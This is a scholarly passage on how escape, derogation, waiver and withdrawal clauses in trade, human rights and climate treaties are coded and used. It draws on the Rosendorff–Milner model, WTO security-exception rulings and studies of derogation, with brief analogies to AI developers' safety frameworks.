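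The United States has not accepted the panel's view. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that every panel that has considered the question has rejected the claim that Article XXI(b) is wholly self-judging. But the Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* notes that in early 2023 the United States appealed later rulings "into the void", meaning to a WTO Appellate Body that could not hear appeals. *Testing the limits* counted only one panel report on the subject that WTO members had adopted.

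The ruling means that coders should ask whether each condition in a clause is self-judging, rather than whether the whole clause is. Under the emergency heading of Article XXI(b), the member's interests and the need to act are largely self-judging, but the existence of an emergency is not.

The dispute also shows a limit of coding from the text alone, as COIL's coders do. Before the April 2019 ruling, a careful coder could have defended the answer "wholly self-judging", and the clause's wording has not changed since. A dataset should therefore record whether each answer rests on the text or on a ruling, and the date of any ruling. Who decides whether an escape clause applies will matter even more for AI developers' safety frameworks, because the company that wants relief also wrote the conditions.

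### What a state must do in order to escape

**Approval.** Koremenos codes approval as a separate feature. None of the three clauses in the table requires it. A country using Article XIX must give exporting countries a chance to consult, but it may go ahead if they cannot agree. The word "disapprove" appears in the safeguards rules, but it applies to the exporting countries, which may retaliate only in ways that the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods "does not disapprove". A coder who searched for the word without checking whose action it governs would wrongly record that the clause requires approval. The example suggests that approval needs at least three codes: a state may act alone, others may block it, or others must first agree.

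**Protected obligations.** Article 4 of the Covenant lists the provisions that states cannot suspend even in an emergency. Listed rights may still have limits. Freedom of religion is on the list, for example, but Article 18 allows restrictions on practising a religion where they are necessary for purposes such as public safety or health. The UN Human Rights Committee considers that states also cannot suspend some unlisted obligations, including the humane treatment of prisoners and the ban on taking hostages. A coder who uses only the list will therefore record fewer protected obligations than one who also follows the Committee.

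**Notice and reasons.** A state that derogates under Article 4 must tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why. The safeguards rules require more, including public notice of the investigation and a chance for importers and exporters to present evidence and reply to each other. Article XXI requires neither notice nor reasons, and its opening paragraph lets members withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. *The Concept of National Security* notes that no panel has explicitly defined how this right affects review.

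Russia disclosed very little about the emergency in its dispute with Ukraine. It described a "hypothetical" case of unrest near a member's border and said there was information it could not disclose. It then cited a passage in one of Ukraine's own trade reports about the annexation of Crimea and the conflict in eastern Ukraine. The WTO panel accepted this as enough to identify the situation, partly because the events were publicly known. A government relying on a less well-known emergency would probably have had to disclose more.

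**Time limits.** The safeguards rules contain several limits besides the maximum of eight years:

- A country may act before completing its investigation, but only for 200 days, and it should refund the extra tariffs if the investigation does not confirm the injury.
- It must relax any measure expected to last more than a year at regular intervals.
- After a measure ends, it must normally leave the same product alone for as long as the measure lasted, and for at least two years.

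Article 4 sets no maximum duration, but it allows only what the situation strictly requires, and the UN Human Rights Committee applies that test to a derogation's duration as well as its content. DESTA counts a time limit only if it contains a number, so it would miss this limit. A better scheme would have separate codes for a fixed end date, an end that depends on circumstances, and no end.

Coders record what a country gives up by using the clause. A country that imposes a safeguard is supposed to offer the affected exporting countries equivalent trade benefits. If they cannot agree within 30 days, the exporting countries may suspend equivalent benefits, but they must wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules. A safeguard that meets both conditions and ends within three years may therefore draw no retaliation. A coder who records only that the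 clause provides for compensation will overstate what the importing country gives up.

Article XXI does not require a country that invokes it to compensate the countries it harms. The American delegate in 1947 thought that a country harmed by a lawful security measure could still seek "redress of some kind", but only under the general provisions on disputes.

### How the clauses differ between fields

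Helfer says the frequency of escape clauses in different fields is "not well explored", though they are quite common in trade and human rights agreements. None of COIL's headings covers trade, so a low figure for its economic agreements would not mean that trade agreements rarely have escape clauses.

The clauses also differ in design. Trade clauses often rely on compensation, which Helfer also finds in the GATT's provisions on infant industries and the balance of payments. Human rights clauses rely on limits, notice and outside review. This is probably because using them harms different people. A tariff harms exporters abroad, whose governments can withdraw a similar benefit in return. A derogation mainly harms people in the derogating state, and another government would gain nothing by suspending its own population's rights.

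### Telling escape from exception

Article 8 of the Covenant bans forced labour, but it excludes from that term any service that a state demands when an emergency or disaster endangers people's lives or welfare. A government could rely on this provision to order a town's residents to build flood defences. One coder might classify the provision as an escape clause, because it depends on an emergency and gives only temporary relief from the ban. Another might classify it as an exception, because the work never counts as forced labour.

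To distinguish escape clauses from exceptions, coders could code a provision as an escape clause only if it lets a party suspend an obligation that would otherwise cover the conduct. If the wording puts the conduct outside the obligation from the start, they would code the provision as an exception, even if it applies only in emergencies, and record the emergency as its trigger.

Under this rule the provision on emergency service is an exception. To use it, the government does not have to proclaim anything, notify anyone or announce when it stops. The Covenant also allows derogation from the ban on forced labour, though not from the ban on slavery. In a graver emergency the government could therefore use Article 4 as well, so one obligation can have both an exception and an escape clause.

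The rule also classifies the three clauses in the table. Article XIX leaves a country free "to suspend the obligation", and Article 4 permits "measures derogating from" obligations, so both are escape clauses. Article XXI begins "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed", which makes it an exception. This last classification is debatable, because the WTO panel described an emergency as a fundamental change of circumstances. It also held that, unlike with the general exceptions in Article XX, a panel need not first ask whether the measure would have broken the rules in normal times. Both points make the emergency heading look more like an escape clause. But the other two headings of Article XXI(b) require no emergency, and a rule based on wording lets two coders reach the same answer.

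Baccini and colleagues use a different test. Their index of escape clauses in trade agreements counts four provisions:

- suspension of tariff cuts during balance-of-payments problems;
- general safeguards;
- anti-dumping duties, which target imports sold at unfairly low prices;
- countervailing duties, which target subsidised imports.

They include all four because a country that took these measures without such a provision would be breaking the agreement. This is a reasonable way to measure how much flexibility a treaty allows, but it cannot separate escape clauses from exceptions, which also make lawful what would otherwise be a breach. Another coder might well treat anti-dumping duties as a standing permission and leave them out.

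The distinction also has legal consequences. The UN Human Rights Committee considers derogation "clearly distinct" from the restrictions that the Covenant allows in normal times. It says the ordinary power to restrict movement and assembly is generally sufficient during a natural catastrophe or a violent mass demonstration, so derogating from those rights would not be justified. A coder who merges the two categories could not tell when a government had used one in place of the other.

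### Waivers

A waiver relieves a state of an obligation only after others grant it. Article IX of the agreement that established the WTO allows the members, meeting as the Ministerial Conference, to waive a member's obligation in exceptional circumstances. The decision formally requires a three-quarters majority, and it must state the circumstances that justify the waiver, its terms and its end date. If a waiver lasts more than a year, the members must review it annually.

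Most of the features in the table therefore apply to waivers, but the members who grant a waiver, rather than the member that receives it, must give reasons and set the end date. By this standard, a company that excuses itself from its own safety policy has not received a waiver, even if the policy calls it one.

An escape clause that requires prior approval is similar to a waiver, so the coder again needs a rule to tell them apart. One possible rule is to code the provision as a waiver if the approving body may refuse even when the state has met the conditions written in the treaty, and as an escape clause with approval if the body may only check whether the state has met them.

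## Why do states write escape clauses, and do they use them as expected?

Some escape clauses require a state to give something up when it uses them, as the safeguards rules do when they require compensation. This requirement is central to the best-known theory of escape clauses. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) asked why governments that want a trade agreement to last would let each other suspend it. Their article was one of the eight studies in the Rational Design special issue.

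### A model of costly escape

In the model, two countries trade the same good, and their governments set trade barriers every year. Each government cares about tariff revenue, about consumers, who want low barriers, and about the profits of domestic firms, which rise with its own barriers and fall with the other country's. The governments play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both do better if both keep their barriers low than if both raise them, but each is tempted to raise its own.

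The weight a government gives to its firms changes at random from year to year. A sudden fall in world prices, a new technology or a change in campaign finance law may make firms more influential. Each government knows how much pressure it faces at home this year but not how much the other faces, and neither can predict the pressure in later years.

Suppose first that the treaty has no escape clause and that any breach ends cooperation for good. Cooperation then survives every possible shock only if

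max B < δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N)

B is what a government gains by cheating for one year, and max B is the largest value B can take. P and N are its average yearly payoffs when both countries cooperate and when neither does. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. The right-hand side is therefore the value today of all future cooperation. If one shock is large enough to make cheating worth more than that, the treaty collapses, even if both governments would have wanted it back a year later.

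An escape clause gives the government a third choice. It may raise its barriers for a year if it openly pays a cost, k. The other country does not retaliate, because it may want to use the clause itself one day, and the next year both go back to normal. Let K be the highest cost at which a government would still rather escape than end cooperation forever. The government then behaves as follows:

- it complies if its gain from cheating is smaller than both k and K;
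- it escapes if k is no larger than the gain and no larger than K;
- it breaches the treaty if the gain and k are both larger than K.

### A worked example

Suppose that a government gains 1 from breaking the rule in an ordinary year and 10 in a shock year, and values the treaty's future at 8. Complying yields 0. Breach yields the year's gain minus 8, which is −7 in an ordinary year and 2 in a shock year. Using the escape clause yields the year's gain minus the escape cost.

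| Escape cost | Escaping in an ordinary year | Escaping in a shock year | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | Escapes every year |
| 4 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Complies in ordinary years and escapes in shock years |
| 12 | 1 − 12 = −11 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Complies in ordinary years and breaches in shock years |

The cost must be more than 1, or the government will use the escape clause even in ordinary years, and less than 8, or it will prefer to breach the treaty when a shock comes.

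The upper limit on the cost of escaping depends on how much the government values the treaty's future, not on the size of the shock. If a shock year brought a gain of 50, the government would collect the 50 whether it escaped or breached, so the gain would not affect which it chose. But if the value it placed on the treaty's future fell from 8 to 3, an escape cost of 4 would lead it to breach. If that value fell below 1, no escape cost would work, because the government would break the treaty even in an ordinary year.

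The example assumes the value of 8, which could come from a benefit of 2 a year and a discount factor of 0.8, since 0.8/(1 − 0.8) × 2 = 8. In the full model, this value depends on the escape cost. If that cost is only 0.5, both governments raise their barriers every year, so the treaty's future is worth little to either. An AI developer that could rewrite its safety framework without losing money or anyone's trust would be in much the same position.

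Rosendorff and Milner add an earlier stage in which the two governments agree on the cost. In the example, every cost between 1 and 8 produces the same behaviour, and the payment is a pure loss because in the model the other country does not receive it. The governments should therefore choose a cost just above 1. With shocks of many sizes, the choice is harder because a higher cost prevents more escapes but makes the remaining ones more expensive.

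Nobody in the model has to check whether a shock really happened, because a government that does not need relief will not pay 4 to gain 1. The treaty's institutions only have to tell the other parties who has paid.

Rosendorff and Milner also claim that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Governments that expect to be bound by an agreement for decades will bargain hard over its terms, and they have less reason to do so if they can get temporary relief later. The argument is sensible, but their formal result shows only that cooperation can survive even when governments care less about the future. The model can't show that negotiators will settle sooner, because its two countries are identical and have nothing to disagree about. Rosendorff and Milner note that a government easily captured by its industries would want a lower penalty for escape than one that could resist industry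 pressure, but they leave that negotiation for later research.

### Do states use cheaper clauses more?

If the model is right, states should use an escape clause more often when they lose less by using it. Rosendorff and Milner did not test this statistically, but they compared trade provisions that differ in this respect. A government that used Article XIX of the GATT had to offer compensation or face retaliation, whereas one that imposed antidumping duties owed nothing, because it was supposed to be responding to unfair prices. Governments used Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and the antidumping clause more than 2,000 times after 1970.

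American firms made a similar choice. Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974 puts the safeguard clause into American law. Petitions under it never averaged more than eleven a year, while petitions for antidumping and countervailing duties reached an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s.

These figures fit the model, but the provisions differ in their standards of proof as well as in the compensation or retaliation that may follow. A safeguard requires proof of serious injury, the highest standard of any of them. The economists Hansen and Prusa, who compiled the American figures, think that firms avoided Section 201 because they were unlikely to win. Only 13 of the 92 Section 201 cases between 1975 and 1990 ended in relief for the industry. Rosendorff and Milner reply that firms rarely won because the government wanted to avoid paying compensation or facing retaliation. They may well be right,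 but the number of petitions can't show which explanation is correct.

In the negotiations that created the WTO, governments introduced the three-year delay on retaliation against safeguards and banned "voluntary" export restraints, under which an importing country pressed an exporter to limit its own sales. Exporters had often accepted these restraints because they could charge more for the goods they still sold, so the arrangement included a kind of compensation. Rosendorff and Milner treat both changes as evidence that governments deliberately adjust the burden of using an escape clause. But the same negotiations also tightened the test for serious injury, so any later change in the use of safeguards would reflect both a lighter burden and a stricter test.

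Arms control is harder for the theory to explain. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks have no escape clause, although some allow withdrawal with notice. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that governments face fewer surprises at home over arms control, because the public and interest groups are less involved. Another plausible explanation is that the harm from suspending an arms limit could outlast the suspension. In the model, one country's escape hurts the other for only a year, but a country that suspended a limit on missiles for a year could keep the missiles it built.

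Evidence from newer users of antidumping supports the link between shocks and escape. Bown (2008) studied nine developing countries that had become major users, and compared antidumping cases with production and imports in 28 industries. The industries that sought and won protection were responding to macroeconomic shocks. But the reasons for using antidumping varied greatly between countries, and Bown describes it as a flexible response to many kinds of political and economic shock. This variety makes Rosendorff and Milner's model difficult to refute, because they deliberately left the nature of the shock open, so almost any use of an escape clause could count as a response to one.

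### Do escape clauses lead to deeper commitments?

The insurance argument also implies that governments will promise more if they know they can escape. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this on the GATT and the WTO. All members may impose antidumping duties, but a government can do so only if it has a domestic mechanism for it. Members of the same treaty therefore differ in how much flexibility they have in practice.

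Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries with an antidumping mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO. These countries also agreed to tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. The insurance argument predicts all three results.

A government that has already decided to open its economy might pass an antidumping law to calm its manufacturers. The low tariffs would then result from that decision, not from the law. Causation could also run the other way, since Kucik and Reinhardt found that joining the WTO leads countries to adopt antidumping mechanisms.

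They used statistical corrections for both problems, which makes their evidence much better than a simple comparison. Such corrections usually depend on finding something that affects whether a country has the mechanism but has no other effect on its trade policy. That assumption is hard to meet, because most things that push a government towards an antidumping law also affect how it trades. Lower tariffs may also overstate how far a country has opened its markets, since it can use antidumping duties to restore some of the protection it gave up.

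In *The politics of trade agreement design*, Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) built four indices from DESTA's coding of 587 trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. Two coders read every agreement, and intercoder reliability exceeded 0.75 on Cohen's kappa for nearly all variables.

| Index | What it measures | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 48 yes-or-no items on services, investment, intellectual property, public procurement, product standards and competition | 0 to 48 | 147 agreements score 0; the highest score is 40 |
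| Escape flexibility | Safeguards, balance-of-payments suspensions, antidumping duties and countervailing duties | 0 to 4 | 73 agreements score 0 and 260 score 4 |
| Transitional flexibility | The longest time, in years, that a country has to complete its tariff cuts | 0 to 25 in practice | About half the agreements score 0 |
| Flexibility strings | Six limits on safeguards, antidumping duties and subsidies | 0 to 6 | 195 agreements score 0; the highest score is 5 |

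Each item in an index has equal weight. The team also used a Rasch model, a statistical method that estimates a single underlying level of depth from the same 48 answers. The two depth scores had a correlation of 0.94, but this is a weak check because an agreement's score in a standard Rasch model also depends only on how many items it contains.

Deeper agreements were more flexible. Baccini and colleagues estimated that moving from the lowest to the highest depth score raises the probability that an agreement has all four escape provisions by 63 percentage points (confidence interval 52 to 71). The same change in depth adds about eight years to the time allowed for tariff cuts.

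More flexible agreements also had more strings, or limits on using their escape provisions. Agreements with all four escape provisions are 83 percentage points less likely to have no strings than agreements with none of the provisions. This supports the idea that negotiators try to keep escape from becoming too easy. But the coders counted some strings only if the agreement referred to WTO rules, so they scored some European agreements too low because these set the same limits on safeguards without mentioning the WTO. The average number of strings is also slightly lower among agreements with four escape provisions than among those with three.

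The relationship between depth and escape provisions was weaker for democracies. In shallow agreements, those with a depth score of 10 or less, democracies had an average of 2.88 escape provisions and other countries had 1.95. In deeper agreements the averages were almost equal, at 3.57 and 3.64. Baccini and colleagues think this is because voters notice and dislike high tariffs, so democratic governments that want to protect an industry prefer less visible measures such as antidumping duties, and need permission for them even in shallow agreements. If so, some escape clauses exist to hide protection from voters as well as to insure against shocks.

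The findings do not show whether escape clauses make deep agreements possible or deep agreements lead to escape clauses, for instance by threatening more industries, which then lobby for ways out. Baccini and colleagues did not test which comes first, but they suspect that depth usually does, because governments announce how ambitious an agreement will be long before they negotiate its escape provisions. If so, flexibility is partly a concession to the agreement's opponents, and adding an escape clause to a shallow agreement would not by itself make it deeper. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, similarly criticizes research on rational design for relying heavily on finished institutions as evidence.

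Part of the relationship could reflect length, since longer agreements are likely to contain more provisions of every kind. Baccini and colleagues controlled for depth for this reason when they studied strings, but they had no similar control when they studied depth and escape provisions. The relationship still held when they dropped the 147 agreements with a depth score of zero, and when they allowed for agreements tending to become deeper and more flexible over time.

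Another problem with the depth index is that none of its 48 items measures tariff cuts, which Baccini and colleagues call an important determinant of depth. An agreement that abolished all tariffs and did nothing else would score zero. Yet the escape provisions mostly allow a country to put tariffs or other duties back on imported goods. The study therefore relates commitments on matters such as patents and services to ways of escaping commitments on goods. This still provides some evidence about which kinds of agreement have escape clauses, but it does not directly test whether governments promise more when they can take back that same promise.

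### Does uncertainty lead to more flexibility?

Baccini and colleagues found that agreements among countries that had recently become democracies had no more escape provisions than other agreements, and gave members less time to cut tariffs. They had expected more escape provisions, because if escape clauses are insurance, governments should want more of them when the future looks uncertain.

*Tightening or Loosening?* (Biffi and Winkler 2026) tests the idea more directly on 251 bilateral trade agreements from 1990 to 2020. It measures uncertainty with the World Uncertainty Index, which counts how often the word "uncertain" and its variants appear in the Economist Intelligence Unit's country reports, relative to the length of each report. It records a spike if the index for at least one of the two countries rose by two standard deviations within a year.

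Agreements negotiated during a spike were deeper. Japan and Vietnam, for example, signed a comprehensive agreement at the end of 2008, during a severe shock to Japan's trade and a period of inflation and unemployment in Vietnam. Across the sample, Biffi and Winkler estimate that depth increased by 11 to 16 percent, depending on the measure and the controls. These percentages appear to be shares of the whole scale, not of a typical agreement's depth. The lowest comes from an increase of about 0.40 on a scale that runs from −1.5 to 2.1.

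The evidence on flexibility was mixed. When Biffi and Winkler controlled for the countries' earlier agreements, a spike came with a statistically significant increase of 0.37 on DESTA's scale of four escape provisions. When they controlled instead for the period in which the countries signed, the increase was 0.15 and not significant. The number of strings did not change significantly in either case.

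Biffi and Winkler attribute the greater depth to lobbying by multinational companies. In a crisis, a government is more likely to seize foreign investments or impose new regulations that keep out imports, so these companies lobby harder for a treaty that forbids such measures. The explanation is plausible, and they cite research showing that companies lobby more in uncertain times, but their main models do not measure lobbying over the agreements in the sample.

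This finding challenges the assumption that uncertainty mainly produces flexibility, but it does not refute Rosendorff and Milner. The 95 percent confidence interval around the estimate of 0.15 runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the true effect on flexibility could still be fairly large. The two studies also concern different kinds of uncertainty. Biffi and Winkler measured turbulence during negotiations. In Rosendorff and Milner's 2001 model, governments worry about pressure that may arise years after they sign, and they can worry about this even in calm times.

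Selection may be a problem here too, because a spike slightly increased the chance that two countries would sign an agreement at all. Biffi and Winkler used the distance between countries to correct for this, assuming that distance affects whether countries sign but not how deep the agreement is. Their main result held, but the assumption is debatable because neighbouring countries may also have more reason to harmonise their rules.

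### What happened to compensation?

Under the 2001 model, a country that uses an escape clause willingly accepts a penalty to convince its partners that it will comply again. Safeguards under GATT Article XIX stopped working this way. Helfer reports Krzysztof Pelc's finding that compensation and retaliation declined steeply until they hardly mattered, although governments kept using the safeguards.

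Governments turned to what Pelc calls "appeals to exception", in which a country that wants relief must show that it faces the circumstances described in the clause. Other countries can challenge its claim in WTO dispute settlement, as they did when the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. Pelc regards compensation and appeals to exception as alternative ways to provide flexibility without encouraging abuse.

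Proof of a shock might replace payment in the worked example. Suppose a government pays nothing to escape, but has an even chance of being caught if it falsely claims a shock, and loses 4 if caught. In an ordinary year, a false claim would gain it 1 but lose it 2 on average, so it complies. In a real shock year, it escapes without paying. This improves on compensation because an honest government keeps the whole benefit of its escape, but it works only if someone outside the government can find out whether the shock was real.

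Rosendorff and Milner could reply that proving injury and defending a case are themselves costs, since they count legal and technical requirements among the costs of escape. On that reading, Pelc's finding changes only the kind of cost a state bears. Even so, the institution in their model only announces who has borne the cost, whereas a WTO panel has to decide whether an emergency exists. Pelc's finding also matters for coding, because governments relied on compensation less and less during the GATT period even though the text of Article XIX provided for it throughout.

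Besides compensating trading partners, the postwar trade system combined flexible treaties with support for people at home who lost from trade. *A Domestic Political Economy of Package Treaties* (Mosley and Rosendorff 2024) argues that this combination no longer works as well as it once did. If this is right, a government may come under pressure to abandon a trade agreement, even one with a well-designed escape clause.

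### Who suspends human rights obligations?

Derogation clauses in human rights treaties rely on notice and outside review instead of compensation. Many lawyers have worried that repressive governments would use these clauses to excuse abuse.

*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) compared derogations with states of emergency worldwide from 1976 to 2007. The countries most likely to derogate were stable democracies where courts could hold the executive to account and voters could remove it. According to Helfer, these governments also generally said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments with weak courts, or leaders whom voters could not easily remove, had less reason to derogate. Those that did generally gave no such details and derogated for several years in a row.

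Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that a derogation gives a government time and legal room to deal with a crisis. The government also uses it to signal to voters, courts and interest groups at home that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. The international announcement therefore matters mainly because of its domestic audience, which is not what the treaties' drafters intended.

This fits the worked example if the 8 stands for the loss courts and voters would impose on a government for openly breaking the treaty. A government facing that loss will accept some burden to suspend rights lawfully, such as explaining itself and setting an end date. If the loss is only 0.5, the government has no reason to accept the burden and can break the treaty instead. A notice without reasons or an end date is almost no burden, which may be why some repressive governments send one anyway.

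The finding is about which governments file notices, not which governments suspend rights. A government that imprisons its opponents without telling the other parties does not appear in a list of derogations. The separate data on states of emergency can reveal emergencies for which a government never gave notice. But neither dataset would record a government that suppressed rights without giving notice or declaring an emergency.

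Countries with strong courts also tend to have well-staffed foreign ministries and governments used to following legal procedures. Any of these might explain why they send notices to treaty bodies, so the pattern doesn't show that strong courts cause derogations.

*Pandemic Pass?*, a more recent study of derogations during COVID-19, finds that the countries that derogated do not match the earlier finding that democracies are the most likely to do so. The pandemic was unusual because it struck almost every country at about the same time. The earlier pattern may therefore hold only for emergencies that affect one country or a few, such as an insurrection or a terrorist campaign.

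Neumayer's *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* compares violations of individual rights during and outside derogation periods, in a global sample from 1981 to 2008. During derogations, autocracies increased their violations both of rights that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend and of rights that it protects even in an emergency. Anocracies, which combine democratic and autocratic features, increased violations of some rights in each group. Democracies showed no statistically significant change. Neumayer concludes that the Covenant fails to protect the rights that states may not suspend in the countries where those rights most need protection.

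The evidence for that conclusion is good, but it does not show that derogating causes abuse. Governments derogate during wars and uprisings, when autocracies would probably commit more violations anyway. Some governments may also have planned a crackdown before they sent the notice. To isolate the effect of derogating, a researcher would have to compare governments that derogated with similar governments that faced similar emergencies and did not.

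The result for democracies is just as hard to interpret. The Covenant's limits on derogation or their own courts may have restrained them. They may also never have intended to go beyond what the treaty allows, in which case they would have behaved the same way under looser limits. The same problem affects the trade studies, because a government that intends to comply has the least to lose by accepting strict conditions on escape. If such governments choose well-designed escape clauses more often than others, their good record will make the clauses look more effective than they are.

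## How are withdrawal clauses coded, and what do notice and waiting periods do?

A government that cannot get enough relief from an escape clause may consider leaving the treaty. Huikuri and Shim (2024) point out in *Never Let Me Go* that the time this takes varies enormously. A member of the International Monetary Fund may leave at any time. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on energy trade and investment, must keep protecting existing foreign investments for another 20 years. A dataset that recorded only whether each treaty has a withdrawal clause would code both the same way.

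### What coders record

Six questions cover most of the differences. The table gives the answers for four treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972.

| Question | Paris Agreement on climate change | Energy Charter Treaty | ABM Treaty | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a party withdraw? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clause |
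| How long is the waiting period? | Three years | Five years | None | No clause |
| How long is the notice period? | One year | One year | Six months | No clause |
| Must the party give reasons? | No | No | Yes | No clause |
| Who judges the reasons? | Nobody | Nobody | The withdrawing party | No clause |
| Which obligations survive? | Only those that survive under general law | Protection of existing investments, for 20 years | Only those that survive under general law | No clause |

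Most withdrawal clauses do not require a party to give reasons. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, describes the usual notice as a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives the date of departure. Arms control treaties are the main exception. A party leaving the ABM Treaty had to describe the "extraordinary events" that had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it decided for itself whether they had done so. Recording only the duty to give reasons, and not who judges them, would make the treaty look harder to leave than it was. The conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO) do not require reasons, but the organisation often asks for them and governments often comply.

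The most common notice periods are twelve months and six months. The study of 2,090 environmental agreements described earlier counts notice of less than twelve months as a form of flexibility. This separates the two common periods but groups treaties that require one year's notice with those that require three. Some notice periods have no fixed length. Under the Geneva Conventions, a withdrawal normally takes effect after a year, but a state at war stays bound until peace returns and protected persons have been released and repatriated.

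A state that leaves the American Convention on Human Rights must still answer for earlier violations. Trinidad and Tobago's exit took effect in 1999, for example, but the Inter-American Commission could still hear complaints about the government's earlier actions. Treaties generally work this way, and customary law also continues to bind a state that leaves, so a coder learns more by recording only the obligations that a particular treaty adds to these general rules.

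### Helfer's five types

Helfer sorted withdrawal clauses into five types, using drafting guides published by the UN and other organisations. The examples here come from several sources.

1. **A party may leave at any time.** The 2005 investment treaty between Angola and South Africa has a clause of this kind.
2. **A party may not leave for a fixed number of years.** The years run from the treaty's entry into force or from the state's own ratification. The Paris Agreement belongs here.
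3. **A party may leave only at fixed intervals.** Under a 2008 investment treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg Economic Union, a government that misses the twelve-month window for giving notice is committed for another 20 years.
4. **A party may leave only on a particular occasion.** A date or an event defines the occasion.
5. **A party leaves automatically when it ratifies a later treaty.** Some ILO conventions work this way.

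An earlier version of the list, in *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005), had silence as a sixth type and described the fourth as a "single occasion" rather than a "particular occasion". The change of wording affects the coding. The ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal only after extraordinary events, which fits "particular occasion" fairly well but "single occasion" less well, because such events could happen more than once.

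The types cover when a state may leave, but not notice, reasons or surviving obligations. They also don't separate short waiting periods from long ones, so a treaty that bars withdrawal for one year and a treaty that bars it for thirty both belong to the second type. The types are useful for describing clauses, but a statistical study needs the separate answers in the table.

### Working out the earliest exit date

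The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016 (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). An original party could therefore give notice from 4 November 2019 and leave on 4 November 2020. When President Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, it still had to wait almost three and a half years. It left on the first possible day, the day after the 2020 presidential election.

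A coder could easily get a similar calculation wrong, because the Paris Agreement's three-year waiting period runs separately for each party. A state that joined in 2021 had to wait until 2024 to give notice.

Clauses also differ in whether a state can give notice during the waiting period. Under the Paris Agreement it cannot, so the waiting and notice periods add up to four years. A 2012 investment treaty between Gabon and Turkey lets either side end it "at the end of the initial ten-year period" by giving one year's notice, so a government can send notice in the ninth year and leave after ten years instead of eleven.

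A treaty may have a second way out. Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a state that leaves its 1992 parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, also leaves the Paris Agreement. The Framework Convention has the same three-year wait and one-year notice, but its waiting period had ended long before 2017. The United States could have given notice in June 2017 and left both treaties a year later. A coder who read only the main withdrawal clause would have dated the earliest exit more than two years too late.

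### Commitments that continue after withdrawal

The Energy Charter Treaty's 20-year survival clause, also known as a sunset clause, protects companies that cannot easily take their money back. A firm that builds a power station may need decades to recover the cost, so a year's notice would be of little use to it. A long waiting period would help a firm that invested when the treaty began, but not one that invested just before the period ended. A survival clause protects every investment made before the withdrawal takes effect.

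Huikuri and Shim combined these features into one number for bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. They coded 2,536 treaties by hand. Their "effective commitment period" is how long a treaty would bind a government that ratified it and decided to leave the next day:

effective commitment period = initial term + notice period + survival period

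The initial term is the time before a party may first end the treaty, and it is zero if a party may leave at any time. The results range from six months to 51 years. By the same formula, the Paris Agreement scores 4 years and the Energy Charter Treaty scores 26 (5 + 1 + 20).

Only 3 percent of the investment treaties allow withdrawal at any time. Another 49 percent allow it at any time after an initial term, and 35 percent allow it only during set windows. A government that misses a window must normally wait for the next one.

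The measure is a clear improvement on a yes-or-no code, but it has weaknesses. It adds the notice period to the initial term even when the two can overlap, so it apparently counts one year too many for the Gabon–Turkey treaty. It treats a treaty with exit windows like one that a party can leave at any time after the initial term, although missing a window could bind a government for another ten or twenty years. It also counts a year of full membership and a year of the survival period equally, even though the treaty no longer protects new investments during the survival period.

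### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause, so when North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving, the Vienna Convention's default rule applied. That rule allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw.

The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that neither condition applied. It reasoned that the drafters had left out a withdrawal clause deliberately, because they put one in the Covenant's First Optional Protocol, a companion treaty on individual complaints. It also reasoned that the rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them when its government changes, so the Covenant is not the kind of temporary treaty that a state may normally leave. The UN Secretary-General reached the same result on the ground that North Korea needed the consent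 of every other party. Denmark formally refused its consent.

North Korea seems to have accepted this. It submitted an overdue report to the Committee in 2000 and took part in the Committee's examination of the report in 2001.

Other governments have left organisations whose founding treaties had no exit clause. Indonesia left the UN in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight Eastern European allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. They returned within a few years, agreed to treat the departure as a temporary absence, and in some cases paid part of the dues for the missing years. Some scholars take this as evidence that the law forbids such withdrawals. Helfer concludes, more practically, that barring withdrawal may not be the best way to keep states cooperating. Both readings are consistent with the record, since the rule did not stop these governments from leaving but did affect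 the terms of their return.

### Why some treaties have long notice periods and others long waits

Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) examines whether negotiators match exit terms to the problem a treaty is meant to solve. It uses 142 agreements, apparently COIL's first sample. According to Helfer, 60 percent had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. The share was 70 percent in COIL's larger sample and nearly 90 percent in an older survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971, so it depends a good deal on which treaties researchers include.

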